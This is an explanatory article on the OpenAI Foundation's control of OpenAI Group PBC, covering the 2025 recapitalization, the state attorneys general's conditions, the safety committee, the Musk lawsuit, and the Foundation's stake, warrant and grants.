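# The OpenAI Foundation: the nonprofit that controls OpenAI

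## What is the OpenAI Foundation, and how did it come to control the company?

The OpenAI Foundation is a Delaware nonprofit corporation that controls OpenAI Group PBC, the company that makes ChatGPT and OpenAI's other AI models. It began in 2015 as OpenAI, Inc. and took its present name on 28 October 2025, when OpenAI finished reorganising the business beneath it in a transaction it calls the recapitalization. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints every member of the company's board and can replace any of them at any time. It also owns roughly a quarter of the company's shares. The Foundation and the company share the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people.

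### Three legal terms

A nonprofit corporation has directors and staff, as any company does, but no shareholders. It may make a profit but can't distribute it to the people who run the corporation. Its purpose is written in its certificate of incorporation, the founding document on file with the state.

The directors owe a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty of care and loyalty. Directors of a charity owe this duty to its purpose, whereas directors of an ordinary company owe it to the company and its shareholders. A charity director who turns down a lucrative deal because it would damage the charity's purpose is fulfilling this duty.

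A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company with shareholders. Its directors must balance the shareholders' financial return against a stated public benefit and the interests of others the business affects. That gives them more freedom than the directors of a conventional company to put the public first, but it doesn't require them to do so whenever the public's interests conflict with the shareholders'. Most of the argument over OpenAI's structure is about this difference between being allowed to put the public first and being required to.

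### From charity to capped profit

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015, partly because they worried that Google, which owned the AI laboratory DeepMind, would build AGI first and answer to its shareholders. They made OpenAI a nonprofit so that it wouldn't have to answer to investors. Donors gave $130.5 million, including about $38 million from Musk.

By 2017 the founders had decided that they needed a for-profit arm to pay for computing power and researchers. Musk wanted control of it, the others refused, and he left the board in 2018. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary that was controlled by the nonprofit and capped investors' returns.

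This limit, called the profit cap, let each investor earn up to a fixed multiple of their investment. Everything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. Under a hypothetical cap of ten times, for example, someone who invested $1 million could receive at most $10 million, however large the company grew. OpenAI said in 2019 that if it succeeded, it would create orders of magnitude more value than it would owe to investors and staff. On that assumption, the nonprofit held the most valuable claim, because it would receive everything left after investors and staff were paid.

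Other safeguards came with the cap. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that OpenAI's Charter, its published statement of principles, came before their financial stakes. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a stake in the business, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Altman described much of this to Congress in May 2023, saying it kept OpenAI focused on its long-term mission.

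Six months later, on 17 November 2023, the board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications". The bylaws allowed a majority of directors to remove a fellow director from the board by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting, and shareholders had no vote. But within three days 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit. Microsoft, by far the largest investor, offered to hire Altman and any staff who followed. Altman returned on 22 November, and two of the directors who had removed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their seats. He rejoined the board in March 2024, after the law firm WilmerHale investigated and concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

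The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but its decision was reversed within five days because staff could leave and investors could withhold money, and the nonprofit could do little without either. The failure may partly reflect how the directors handled this dismissal rather than a weakness in nonprofit control itself. They gave almost no public explanation at the time, and Toner set out their reasons only in May 2024.

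### The plan to end nonprofit control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed ending the nonprofit's control of the company. The for-profit subsidiary would become a public benefit corporation (PBC) that ran and controlled the whole business. The nonprofit would receive shares in the PBC and hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. In effect, the nonprofit would have become a rich grant-making charity with no authority over how OpenAI built or released AI.

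Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter published in April 2025 by legal scholars, nonprofit leaders and former OpenAI employees, made the fullest case against the nonprofit giving up control of the company. OpenAI's charitable purpose is to ensure that AGI goes well for humanity, and the letter's central argument was that control over a leading AI company serves that purpose better than any sum of money could. It argued that selling control, even at a fair price, would therefore deprive the nonprofit of its best means of pursuing that purpose.

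Second, they argued that under the plan, the people deciding how to develop AGI would no longer owe a legal duty to the public. The nonprofit's directors owed one, and a state attorney general could enforce it. Only shareholders could sue a PBC's board over how it balanced profit against public benefit, and shareholders have an obvious reason to favor profit.

Not for Private Gain also listed other protections that might be lost. Profits above the cap would reportedly go to investors. The existing structure reserved AGI for the nonprofit, and OpenAI's contract withheld it from Microsoft, but after the change it would presumably belong to the PBC. OpenAI had not said whether the new company would honour a promise in the Charter to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before it did.

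OpenAI justified the change by its need for capital. Altman wrote in May 2025 that serving everyone who wanted its AI required hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually require trillions. He added that the capped-profit structure had made sense when one AGI effort looked likely to dominate, but no longer did now that there were many. These are arguments for ordinary shares, but they do not explain why the nonprofit had to lose control. OpenAI soon showed that it could adopt ordinary shares while the nonprofit kept control.

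### Why two attorneys general had a say

The letter went to Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, the attorneys general of Delaware and California. A charity has no shareholders to sue directors who stray from its mission, and its beneficiaries are often too scattered to act, especially when, as with OpenAI, the beneficiary is humanity. So the law gives a public official the job of holding directors to account. Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, makes its attorney general the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries. California's attorney general supervises charitable property held in the state, including OpenAI's.

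Jennings opened a review on 9 October 2024, after news of a coming conversion but before OpenAI had published its plan. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), her office retained independent counsel and a financial adviser, the investment bank Moelis & Company, and worked alongside Bonta's office. It examined whether the safety mission would still come first, whether the nonprofit would keep control, and whether the nonprofit would be treated fairly, both financially and in its access to OpenAI's technology.

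On 5 May 2025 OpenAI reversed course and said the nonprofit would keep control of the subsidiary, which would still become a PBC. OpenAI (2025) attributed the decision to hearing from civic leaders and to "constructive dialogue" with the two attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice described its own role more strongly, as "engagement and prompting". In both accounts the states' involvement was a cause of the change, but neither shows how much of the pressure came from elsewhere.

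Even after the reversal, OpenAI removed the profit caps in its 2019 structure. Microsoft, venture capital firms, employees and the Foundation now all hold regular equity that grows in proportion to the company's value, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. The nonprofit gave up its claim to everything above the caps in exchange for a fixed share of the company. In a follow-up letter, Not for Private Gain objected that under the May plan the PBC's directors would still have no fiduciary duty to put the mission ahead of investors, so a nonprofit might control a company whose board also served other interests. The two states later obtained conditions that partly address this objection, including a special rule for safety decisions.

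California's attorney general signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI on 27 October 2025. Delaware's attorney general issued a Statement of No Objection the next day, and the recapitalization closed. In *Built to benefit everyone*, board chair Bret Taylor (2025) wrote that the recapitalization followed nearly a year of talks with both offices and that OpenAI had made several changes as a result. The Delaware statement records that the attorney general, given certain commitments, chose not to oppose the transaction. It is narrower than a ruling because no judge had to find the terms lawful or fair.

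### Which words bind the Foundation

The directors' duty is to the purpose set out in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation. The certificate commits the nonprofit "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" and rules out "the private gain of any person". In February 2026, Fortune reported that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from the shorter mission statement in its tax return.

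The nonprofit's certificate of incorporation is legally binding. Under Delaware law, an act that contradicts a charity's certificate is outside the corporation's powers, and the attorney general can challenge it. The mission line in a tax return describes the organisation to the tax authority and the public. Editing that line may reflect what OpenAI's managers want to emphasise, but it does not amend the certificate or reduce anyone's duties.

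Like the tax return, the certificate's core phrase, that AGI should benefit all of humanity, does not contain the word "safely". The Delaware Department of Justice still reads safety into the mission, which it describes as "including through the safe development and distribution of such technology", and it made its decision conditional on the mission staying in place. A director who ignored safety would have trouble reconciling that with a duty to benefit humanity. The wording does not specify how much risk the duty permits, so that is a matter of judgment.

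### Musk v. Altman

In August 2024 Musk, who had by then founded a rival company, xAI, sued in federal court in California over OpenAI's change of course. He mainly claimed breach of charitable trust, alleging that he had given money for a particular charitable purpose and that the recipients had used it for another. Chakraborty's *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits* lists the defendants to that claim as Altman, Brockman and the Foundation. Musk also claimed unjust enrichment and accused Microsoft of aiding the breach.

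Musk's lawyer Steven Molo compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over the building and sold the Picassos. OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk's donations had no conditions attached, so he had no trust to enforce. They added that he had himself supported the idea of a for-profit arm and was suing to hurt a competitor.

Musk sought remedies that would have reversed most of the changes described above. He wanted Altman and Brockman removed from their posts and the for-profit company dismantled. He also wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay the Foundation up to $150 billion, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The Foundation stood to become much richer if he won, even though it was a defendant.

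None of this was decided, because of the time limits for filing suit. FindLaw gives these as three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. OpenAI argued that they had started running much earlier, because Musk's direct donations stopped in 2017 and the for-profit subsidiary dated from 2019. Musk answered that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023, which he said had removed the profit caps. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers twice declined to end the case on this point before trial. She regarded the date as a disputed fact and left it for the jury, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

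On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony in Oakland and less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late on both claims. Following the verdict form, they skipped every remaining question, including whether anyone had breached a trust. The jury was advisory, so the judge could have decided otherwise, but she accepted the verdict as the court's own and dismissed the claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The claim against Microsoft failed as a result.

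The jury's finding concerned Musk's delay in suing. The court did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose or whether the recapitalization was proper. OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, called the outcome "a substantive one", which is fair in the sense that the jurors weighed evidence about what Musk knew and when. Neither attorney general was a party to the suit, and California's had declined to join it in 2025.

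Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (The Decoder, *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss*, 2026). Gonzalez Rogers suggested that the appeal would be difficult because the date the time limit ran out is a question of fact (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). Even if Musk won on that point, he would still have to prove the breach.

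## What can the Foundation make the company do, and what did the two states require?

The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can veto a short list of major changes, and its safety committee can stop the release of a model. The company's own board and managers decide everything else. The Foundation has not managed the business directly since the recapitalization.

Three documents set out these powers. The company's certificate of incorporation, filed in Delaware on 28 October 2025, binds its directors and shareholders. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is a signed agreement between the state and the Foundation. The third document, Delaware's statement, sets conditions that closely match California's. Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counts 20 concessions in the state documents. Shareholders can sue over promises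 in the certificate, but promises made only to the states depend on the attorneys general to enforce them.

| Power or rule | Company's certificate | California memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing directors | Article IV | Paragraph 2 |
| Removing directors | Article V | Paragraph 2 |
| Consent to six kinds of change | Article IV | Paragraph 7 |
| Mission-only rule on safety and security | Article III | Paragraph 8 |
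| Safety committee's approval right | Separate contract with the Foundation | Paragraphs 9 and 11 |
| Free services and access to models | Separate contract with the Foundation | Paragraph 13 |
| OpenAI Charter | Not included | Paragraph 4 |

### Choosing and removing directors

The Foundation controls the company through Class N Common Stock, which it alone holds. According to *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026), the company's certificate of incorporation gives the Foundation a majority of the votes in director elections as long as it keeps even one Class N share. These shares are separate from the ordinary shares that make up its 26% stake (commentary in Fortune, 2026). The Foundation could therefore still choose the board if it sold ordinary shares or if the company diluted its stake by issuing more.

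The Foundation's board decides whether to give up the Class N stock, and its directors would have to justify doing so as serving the mission. They would probably also have to notify California first, since the Foundation must give the state notice before agreeing to a change of control.

Only the Foundation can appoint directors, but Article V of the certificate lets other shareholders remove them by a two-thirds vote. Those shareholders can remove at most a third of the board in any twelve months, which would be three directors on a nine-seat board. The California memorandum also uses the word "sole" only for the Foundation's power to appoint directors, not for its power to remove them.

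Lawyers disagree about whose shares count towards the two thirds. Not for Private Gain reads the rule as two thirds of all shares, including the Foundation's. Suppose every share carries one vote. If the Foundation votes its 26% against a removal, about 90% of the other shares would have to support it. Fried and Reiter read the rule as two thirds of the shares that the Foundation does not hold, or about 49% of all shares. On either reading, investors could not have removed anyone in October 2025 without Microsoft, because it owned 27% and the remaining investors owned only 47%.

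These figures are illustrations, because each share may not carry exactly one vote. The certificate creates several classes of stock, and it gives the Class N stock a majority of the vote in director elections regardless of how many ordinary shares exist.

Fried and Reiter think the removal power matters little, since the Foundation can immediately appoint a replacement of its choice. Not for Private Gain treats it as a more serious concern, because investors could use it against directors who put the mission ahead of their returns. Both points hold, but investors would gain little from removing a director if the Foundation was determined to appoint another with the same views. The power would matter more if the Foundation's board wanted to avoid a fight with investors.

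### Six changes that need the Foundation's consent

The company must get the Foundation's written approval before it does any of the following:

1. Amend its corporate governance guidelines.
2. Amend Article III of its certificate, which states the mission.
3. Sell material assets or agree to a "Deemed Liquidation Event", a term that usually means a merger or sale that hands the company to new owners.
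4. Issue more Class N stock.
5. Create or issue other shares that carry a vote in director elections. There is an exception for Class B Common Stock, which the company may issue to pay for an acquisition.
6. Change its certificate or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the Class N holder.

Most of this list protects control the Foundation already has. The list doesn't cover ordinary business decisions, such as budgets, prices, executive pay, lobbying or the choice of products. The Foundation can object to any of those, but its only formal response is to replace directors.

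The list doesn't mention a stock market listing either. Not for Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N rights and the safety committee's contractual rights would survive the listing that OpenAI reportedly plans for 2027 or sooner. Under the sixth item, the company can't remove the Class N rights unless the Foundation's board agrees, but investors might press for that agreement before a listing.

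### Safety decisions and everything else

On most matters, the company's directors have only the ordinary duty of a PBC board to balance profit, the public benefit and other people's interests. Delaware law doesn't specify how much weight to give each. Fried and Reiter point out that directors could weight all three equally, or give profit 20% and the others 40% each. A decision satisfies the duty if the directors were informed, they had no personal interest in it, and at least some people of sound judgment would approve it. Directors who fail this test owe damages only if they had a conflict of interest. So a board could lawfully price ChatGPT to earn as much as possible, or keep it cheap so that more people could use it.

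Article III removes this discretion on safety and security, where directors "must solely consider the Mission" and may not consider shareholders' financial interests or any others. Under the article, a director who follows this rule has not breached a duty, no matter how much investors lose.

Suppose a new model might help someone make a biological weapon, and delaying its release would cost the company $5 billion. The balancing duty would let directors count the $5 billion as a reason to release the model, but Article III requires them to ignore the loss to shareholders. They might still argue that the money would serve the mission, say by paying for safety research, and the wording doesn't clearly rule this out. The rule's effect would then depend on how honestly directors separated the benefit to the mission from the benefit to shareholders.

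The rule's scope is also uncertain. The certificate doesn't define "safety and security", as the Fortune commentary noted, and Not for Private Gain found in September 2026 that OpenAI had not publicly explained how it interprets the phrase. Both state documents apply the rule to everything the safety committee's members do or decide in that role, so the committee can bring a matter under the rule by acting on it. Fried and Reiter expect safety questions to arise in many AI projects, which could make the rule very broad.

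Not for Private Gain regretted that the mission-only rule doesn't explicitly cover lobbying. A campaign against a safety law could affect public safety as much as the release of a model does, but if the company treats lobbying as ordinary business, its directors may weigh the law's cost to shareholders.

The Foundation's directors must act for the mission on every subject, including when they appoint a company director or withhold consent. Under Delaware law, a controlling shareholder that blocks the board's decisions may also owe duties to the company's investors. Fried and Reiter doubt that these duties would restrain the Foundation much, because the company's own rules either put the mission first or allow directors to do so.

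### The safety committee's powers on paper

The safety committee belongs to the Foundation's board, not the company's. It oversees how OpenAI handles safety and security when developing and deploying models. It can require measures to reduce a risk, and it can halt a release. Under the California memorandum, it can do this even where "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". OpenAI's managers therefore can't overrule the committee by showing that a model passed the company's own tests.

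The memorandum also required the Foundation and the company to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. This right could extend well beyond releases, which matters because a company can create serious risks while training a model or using it internally, before any customer has access. The memorandum mentions both development and deployment, but a release is the only thing it specifically mentions halting. Whether the committee could stop a training run depends on the wording of the contract and of the committee's founding resolution.

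The public can't read the resolution or the contract. The Foundation's board defined the committee's authority in the resolution, dated 15 September 2024, which the memorandum refers to but doesn't reproduce. In November 2025, Not for Private Gain asked OpenAI to publish the resolution. It was still asking in September 2026, when it also called for the relevant language of the contract. California, however, was to receive the contract promptly, along with any material amendments, and the Foundation must give the state advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority.

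The committee's chair must sit on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. The chair, initially the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees but may not vote. He receives everything the company's directors regularly receive, plus any additional information they get about the safety and security of AI. He can therefore see the company's plans without having a duty to balance them against profit. But he would not learn this way about a problem that staff never reported to the company's directors.

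### The other conditions

Several terms are meant to keep the two boards from having the same members and interests. By late October 2026, the Foundation was to have a second director, besides the committee chair, who does not sit on the company's board. A majority of the company's directors must be independent, meaning they are not employees or managers and have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment. The company's board decides who meets this standard. Not for Private Gain objected that OpenAI already counted some directors as independent despite their ties to it through other organisations. Only independent directors may sit on the company's committees for audit and risk, compensation, and nominating and governance.

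Directors who serve on both boards must take yearly training on their duties in each role, taught by the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. It is odd for a company officer to help teach directors when to put the Foundation's mission ahead of the company, though the outside lawyers may compensate for this.

The company must also give the Foundation, free of charge, the services and resources it reasonably needs for the mission, including staff, advanced research, intellectual property and AI models. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The company can't end the arrangement without the Foundation's written consent. This may be one of the most useful terms in the California memorandum, because the Foundation could use it to demand engineers and access to a frontier model, which a committee of part-time directors can't evaluate by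 itself.

The remaining terms are mostly about information:

- The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.
- Members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to meet California's attorney general twice a year, and senior company staff four times a year.
- The Foundation must give California 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a material reduction in the Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of the state.

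A notice that leaves out required information counts as not filed. The state may hire experts to review the proposed change and charge the Foundation for the reasonable cost. The notice gives the attorney general time to go to court but no right to veto the change.

California also obtained promises that both headquarters would stay in the state, subject to the boards' duties, and that OpenAI would keep working to reduce risks to teenagers. The Delaware Department of Justice's summary lists many of the same commitments, including advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance.

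### How the states could enforce the terms

The memorandum is between California's attorney general and the Foundation, and neither can end it without the other's consent. California can sue to enforce it in San Francisco Superior Court. The memorandum sets no fines or other penalties, so a judge would have to decide on a remedy. Many of the promises concern what the company will do, but the state would most naturally sue the Foundation, which can replace the company's board.

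Fried and Reiter read both states' terms as allowing the attorneys general to intervene against the new structure if OpenAI fails to meet those terms. Delaware can also use its general authority over charities. Jennings told the Financial Times that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". According to Not for Private Gain, either state could in principle act if the Foundation kept company directors who undermined the mission, or if the safety committee let a dangerous model through for commercial reasons.

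In *OpenAI*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded in November 2025, the lawyer Tyler Whitmer, who co-wrote the Not for Private Gain statement, argued that the agreements give the states "additional hooks". He also regards the scheduled meetings as a minimum, since OpenAI would find it hard to refuse a request for more. The states no longer have to rely only on showing that a director breached a broad duty to humanity. They can also point to a missing report or an unfilled seat, which is much easier to prove. It is still harder to prove that a particular release was unsafe, which is the failure the terms exist to prevent. Fried and Reiter warn that the attorneys general may lack the will, the means or the political clout to act.

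Shareholders can also sue the company's board. Whitmer thinks a suit accusing the board of putting profit ahead of safety now has a better chance, because the mission-only rule is in the certificate. But while the company is unlisted, only shareholders who together own at least 2% can sue to enforce the directors' balancing duty. At the October 2025 valuation, that was about $10 billion of stock, and few investors with that much at stake would sue for a change that lowers the company's profits.

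### Comparison with the earlier structure

Not for Private Gain called the outcome a substantial improvement on the plan of December 2024, while still considering it contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. Its comparison of governance under the three arrangements comes to this:

| | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission ahead of profit | On all decisions | No | On safety and security only |
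| Nonprofit's control | Direct management | A minority shareholder's rights | Appoints directors and can halt releases |
| State oversight through the nonprofit | Extends to the whole business | Almost none | Covers the Foundation's powers and the agreed terms |
| AGI reserved for the nonprofit | Yes | No | No |
| Promise to stop and assist a safer rival | Yes | Not mentioned | In the Charter but not the certificate |

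The nonprofit's loss of control over AGI is the hardest change to defend as a technical adjustment. The old terms withheld AGI from Microsoft, so the nonprofit could have decided not to sell the technology at all. Transformer reported that the October 2025 deal extended Microsoft's access through 2032 and included AGI. The Foundation can still object to an unsafe AGI system through the safety committee, but it has no special right to decide who should benefit from a safe one, even though the mission covers benefit to everyone as well as safety.

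The Charter's promise to stop competing with a safer rival and assist it remains, but in a weaker form. A lawyer in Jennings's office described the Charter as "one of the key concessions that we got". The California memorandum commits the company to publish the Charter and describes it as the principles the company will use to carry out the mission. Since the certificate doesn't contain the Charter, a shareholder couldn't sue on the promise directly. The states would have to argue that ignoring the promise broke their agreements or the Foundation's duty to the mission.

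Fried and Reiter see less change than Not for Private Gain does. They consider the new structure very similar to the old one because self-appointed directors still control the business and investors can't dismiss them. Their case is strong on the question they study, which is the risk to investors, but the change is larger for the public. The old for-profit subsidiary's operating agreement required the mission to come first in every decision, whereas the company's directors may now put profit first on anything outside safety and security. The law no longer requires them to choose the mission in those decisions, although the Foundation could still appoint directors who would, and the balancing duty would allow it.

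## What does the Foundation own, and what does it spend?

The Foundation controls the board through its Class N shares, so its ordinary shares matter mainly for their financial value. It would keep control even if it sold all its ordinary shares or new investors diluted them.

Selling shares could still make directors a little easier to remove. Under Not for Private Gain's reading of the removal rule, investors would need the votes of 90% of the shares the Foundation doesn't hold while its stake is 26%, about 86% if its stake is 22%, and two thirds if it has none.

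### The stake and its dilution

When the recapitalization closed, the Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion, which implies that the whole company was worth $500 billion. In its next large funding round, in early 2026, OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion including the new money, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026).

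The existing shares were therefore worth $730 billion, or about 86% of the company after the new investment. If the Foundation held exactly 26% beforehand, its stake fell to 26% × 730/852, or 22.3%. But $35 billion of Amazon's investment depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone, so the stake may fall in stages.

| | Company's value | Foundation's share | Value of the stake |
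|---|---|---|---|
| Closing, October 2025 | $500 billion | 26% | $130 billion |
| 2026 round without Amazon's conditional money | $817 billion | about 23.2% | about $190 billion |
| 2026 round in full | $852 billion | about 22.3% | about $190 billion |

The last two rows are estimates, and any shares the company issued to staff would lower the percentages a little. They fit OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone*, which put the stake at "over $180 billion" after the new round. In June 2026, WIRED's *OpenAI Confidentially Files for IPO on the Heels of SpaceX and Anthropic* gave roughly 25% and more than $200 billion. That percentage looks high, since the Foundation's share would have fallen to 25% after the company issued shares for only about $30 billion of the new money. Either way, the Foundation owned a smaller part of the company after the round, but its stake was worth about $60 billion more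 on paper.

Critics also dispute whether 26% was a fair price for what the nonprofit gave up. Transformer reported that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued a deal at fair market value would have left the nonprofit with more than half the company. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*, object that no independent appraiser confirmed the price. OpenAI responds that the nonprofit's board had independent financial advisers and approved the terms unanimously.

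Whether the nonprofit got a fair deal depends largely on how likely one thinks enormous profits are. The old structure gave it everything above the profit caps. That claim would be worth little if OpenAI became an ordinary successful company, but perhaps most of the value of the business if it built AGI. California's attorney general did not settle the question. The office agreed not to object, relying on the deal being "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit, and reserved all its rights in case OpenAI's information proved wrong.

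### The warrant

The Foundation also holds a warrant that will give it more shares only if, after fifteen years, the company's share price has risen more than tenfold. OpenAI has said the additional equity would be "significant", with more shares the higher the price is above that threshold, but it has not said how many shares the warrant covers.

OpenAI's description suggests a warrant that settles in shares, so that the Foundation receives its gain as stock and pays no cash. Suppose for illustration that the warrant covers N shares, the starting price is $1 and the set price is $10. If the share price ends at $15, each covered share has gained $5 over the set price, and the total gain is $5 × N. At $15 a share, that gain buys N/3 shares. The general formula is:

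shares received = N × (final price − set price) / final price

The Foundation would get N/2 shares at a final price of $20, N/11 at $11, and none at $10 or less. A tenfold rise in the share price over fifteen years means average growth of about 16.6% a year. Such a rise from the October 2025 price would make the company worth $5 trillion, or more if it issues new shares.

One criticism of such a trigger is that it rewards speed over caution, because the body meant to restrain the company gets richer if the company grows very fast. OpenAI presents this link as an advantage because it ties the Foundation's resources to the long-term value the company creates. Taylor makes the same case for the ordinary shares, arguing that the Foundation can spend more on philanthropy as the company becomes more successful.

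The warrant probably encourages risk-taking more than speed. Only the share price at the end of the term counts, so delaying a model by six months would cost the Foundation little unless the delay lowered the price in 2040. But the warrant would be worthless if the company were certain to grow ninefold, and might deliver N/2 shares if the company had an even chance of growing twentyfold or collapsing. The Foundation's directors must still put the mission first, but they could tell themselves that a larger endowment serves the mission, and the warrant makes that argument more tempting.

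In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, Mowshowitz complained that OpenAI had not revealed the formula. He also did not expect OpenAI to honour the warrant, given how the nonprofit had fared so far. His prediction is about conduct fifteen years away, and it would be easier to assess if OpenAI published the contract.

### The tax filing for 2025

The New York Times obtained the Foundation's 2025 tax filing and reported on it in early December 2026. The Foundation valued its interests in the company at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). This included $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to shares. The total made it the largest U.S. charity by assets, ahead of Harvard and the Gates Foundation.

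The rights to shares are probably the warrant, because OpenAI has described no other right of the Foundation to receive stock. The Chinese technology site IT Home (2026) calls them warrants in its account of the filing, though that may be its own wording. Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* reported a "warrant liability" in the company's 2025 accounts but did not identify who held the warrant. If the rights are the warrant, $26.8 billion is an estimate of what it might pay in the future, since it would pay nothing at today's share price.

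The Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025, or roughly 25 cents for every $1,000 of its assets. Nearly all of it went to 208 community nonprofits in a single $40.5 million round of grants. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) described that round as OpenAI's largest outside philanthropic commitment to that date. OpenAI reported $7.6 million in grants in its tax return for 2024.

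### From pledges to payments

The Foundation's largest pledge is $25 billion for health and AI resilience, its term for technical work that reduces AI's risks and helps society withstand them. Taylor announced it on the day the recapitalization closed. OpenAI declined to give a timetable, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026).

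In March 2026 the Foundation made a smaller promise with a deadline, to give $1 billion in grants over the next year, Fortune (2026) reported. By early December it had approved grants of that amount over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to IT Home. The $1 billion is far more than in 2025 and about half a percent of the stake's value. At $1 billion a year, the $25 billion would take 25 years, and longer in practice because some of the $1 billion goes to jobs and community programmes outside the two causes.

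The Foundation can't easily spend more, because most of its wealth is stock in a company that has not yet gone public. To raise $25 billion at the valuation of early 2026, it would have to sell about 13% of its shares. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of nonprofit, labour and philanthropic organisations that campaigned over the restructuring, wants the Foundation to diversify in case AI valuations collapse. If it did, it would gain less from any later growth in the company.

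It has also had to hire people to give the money away. According to Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026), the board began searching for an executive director in March 2026 and had named nobody by late June. Robert Kaiden, formerly of Deloitte and Twitter, is chief financial officer, and Jeff Arnold, an early OpenAI employee, is director of operations. The OpenAI Foundation lists three initial priority programmes:

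- Life Sciences and Curing Diseases, under Jacob Trefethen, who previously directed more than $500 million in science and health grants at the funder Coefficient Giving. In spring 2026 the Foundation announced a forthcoming $100 million in this field, with a focus on Alzheimer's disease.
- AI Resilience, under the OpenAI cofounder Wojciech Zaremba. In June 2026 he was finalising more than $130 million in grants for biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and AI's effects on children, and had paid none of it.
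- Civil Society and Philanthropy, under Anna Makanju, who used to run OpenAI's global policy work. Her programme mainly brings AI tools and training to nonprofits.

The Foundation has separately committed an initial $250 million to work on AI's economic effects. The People-First AI Fund, which made the 2025 community grants, awarded another $9.5 million in June 2026 and planned to award a further $50 million by the end of the year.

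### Whose interests do the grants serve?

Catherine Bracy, who runs the nonprofit TechEquity and helps lead the coalition, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the Foundation was "a glorified corporate social responsibility program", whether it spent $50 million or $50 billion. Other critics called a $2 million OpenAI programme for research on AI's harms "grantwashing". They feared that small grants would give researchers a conflict of interest and discourage independent work, without addressing the largest risks.

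Some of the programmes overlap with the company's interests. Nonprofits that learn to work with AI tools may become OpenAI's customers. Research on model safety could cover work the company would otherwise have to pay for, and a company cofounder leads the programme that funds it. Work on Alzheimer's disease or biosecurity is harder to explain this way, since it would mostly benefit people with no connection to OpenAI. A charity whose purpose concerns AI can't avoid some overlap, so the terms of each grant matter more than its subject. A grant that required the recipient to use ChatGPT would be much more suspect than one that left the choice open.

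The little evidence about grant terms is favourable. PICO California, a community organising network that belongs to the coalition, received $450,000 for general support. Its director, Joseph Tomás McKellar, said the grant set no limits on advocacy beyond the usual ones for charities, and that PICO would keep pressing the Foundation. But during the Musk litigation, OpenAI's lawyers subpoenaed several nonprofit critics, including the San Francisco Foundation, and members of the coalition saw the subpoenas as intimidation. A small charity might well consider both facts when deciding how strongly to criticise a possible funder.

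### Why the Foundation isn't legally a foundation

American tax law divides charities into public charities and private foundations. A private foundation typically gets its money from a single family or company, and it must follow stricter rules than a public charity. The nonprofit's new name and sudden wealth led some commentators to suggest that it had become a private foundation. Ellen Aprill argues in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that it still qualifies as a public charity. The classification depends on tests in the tax code, not on a charity's name.

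If the Foundation were reclassified as a private foundation, it would generally have to pay out 5% of its assets each year. Public charities have no such minimum. Based on the $167 billion in assets in the tax filing, that would be about $8.4 billion a year, roughly 200 times what the Foundation gave in 2025. It would probably have to sell shares every year to raise the money.

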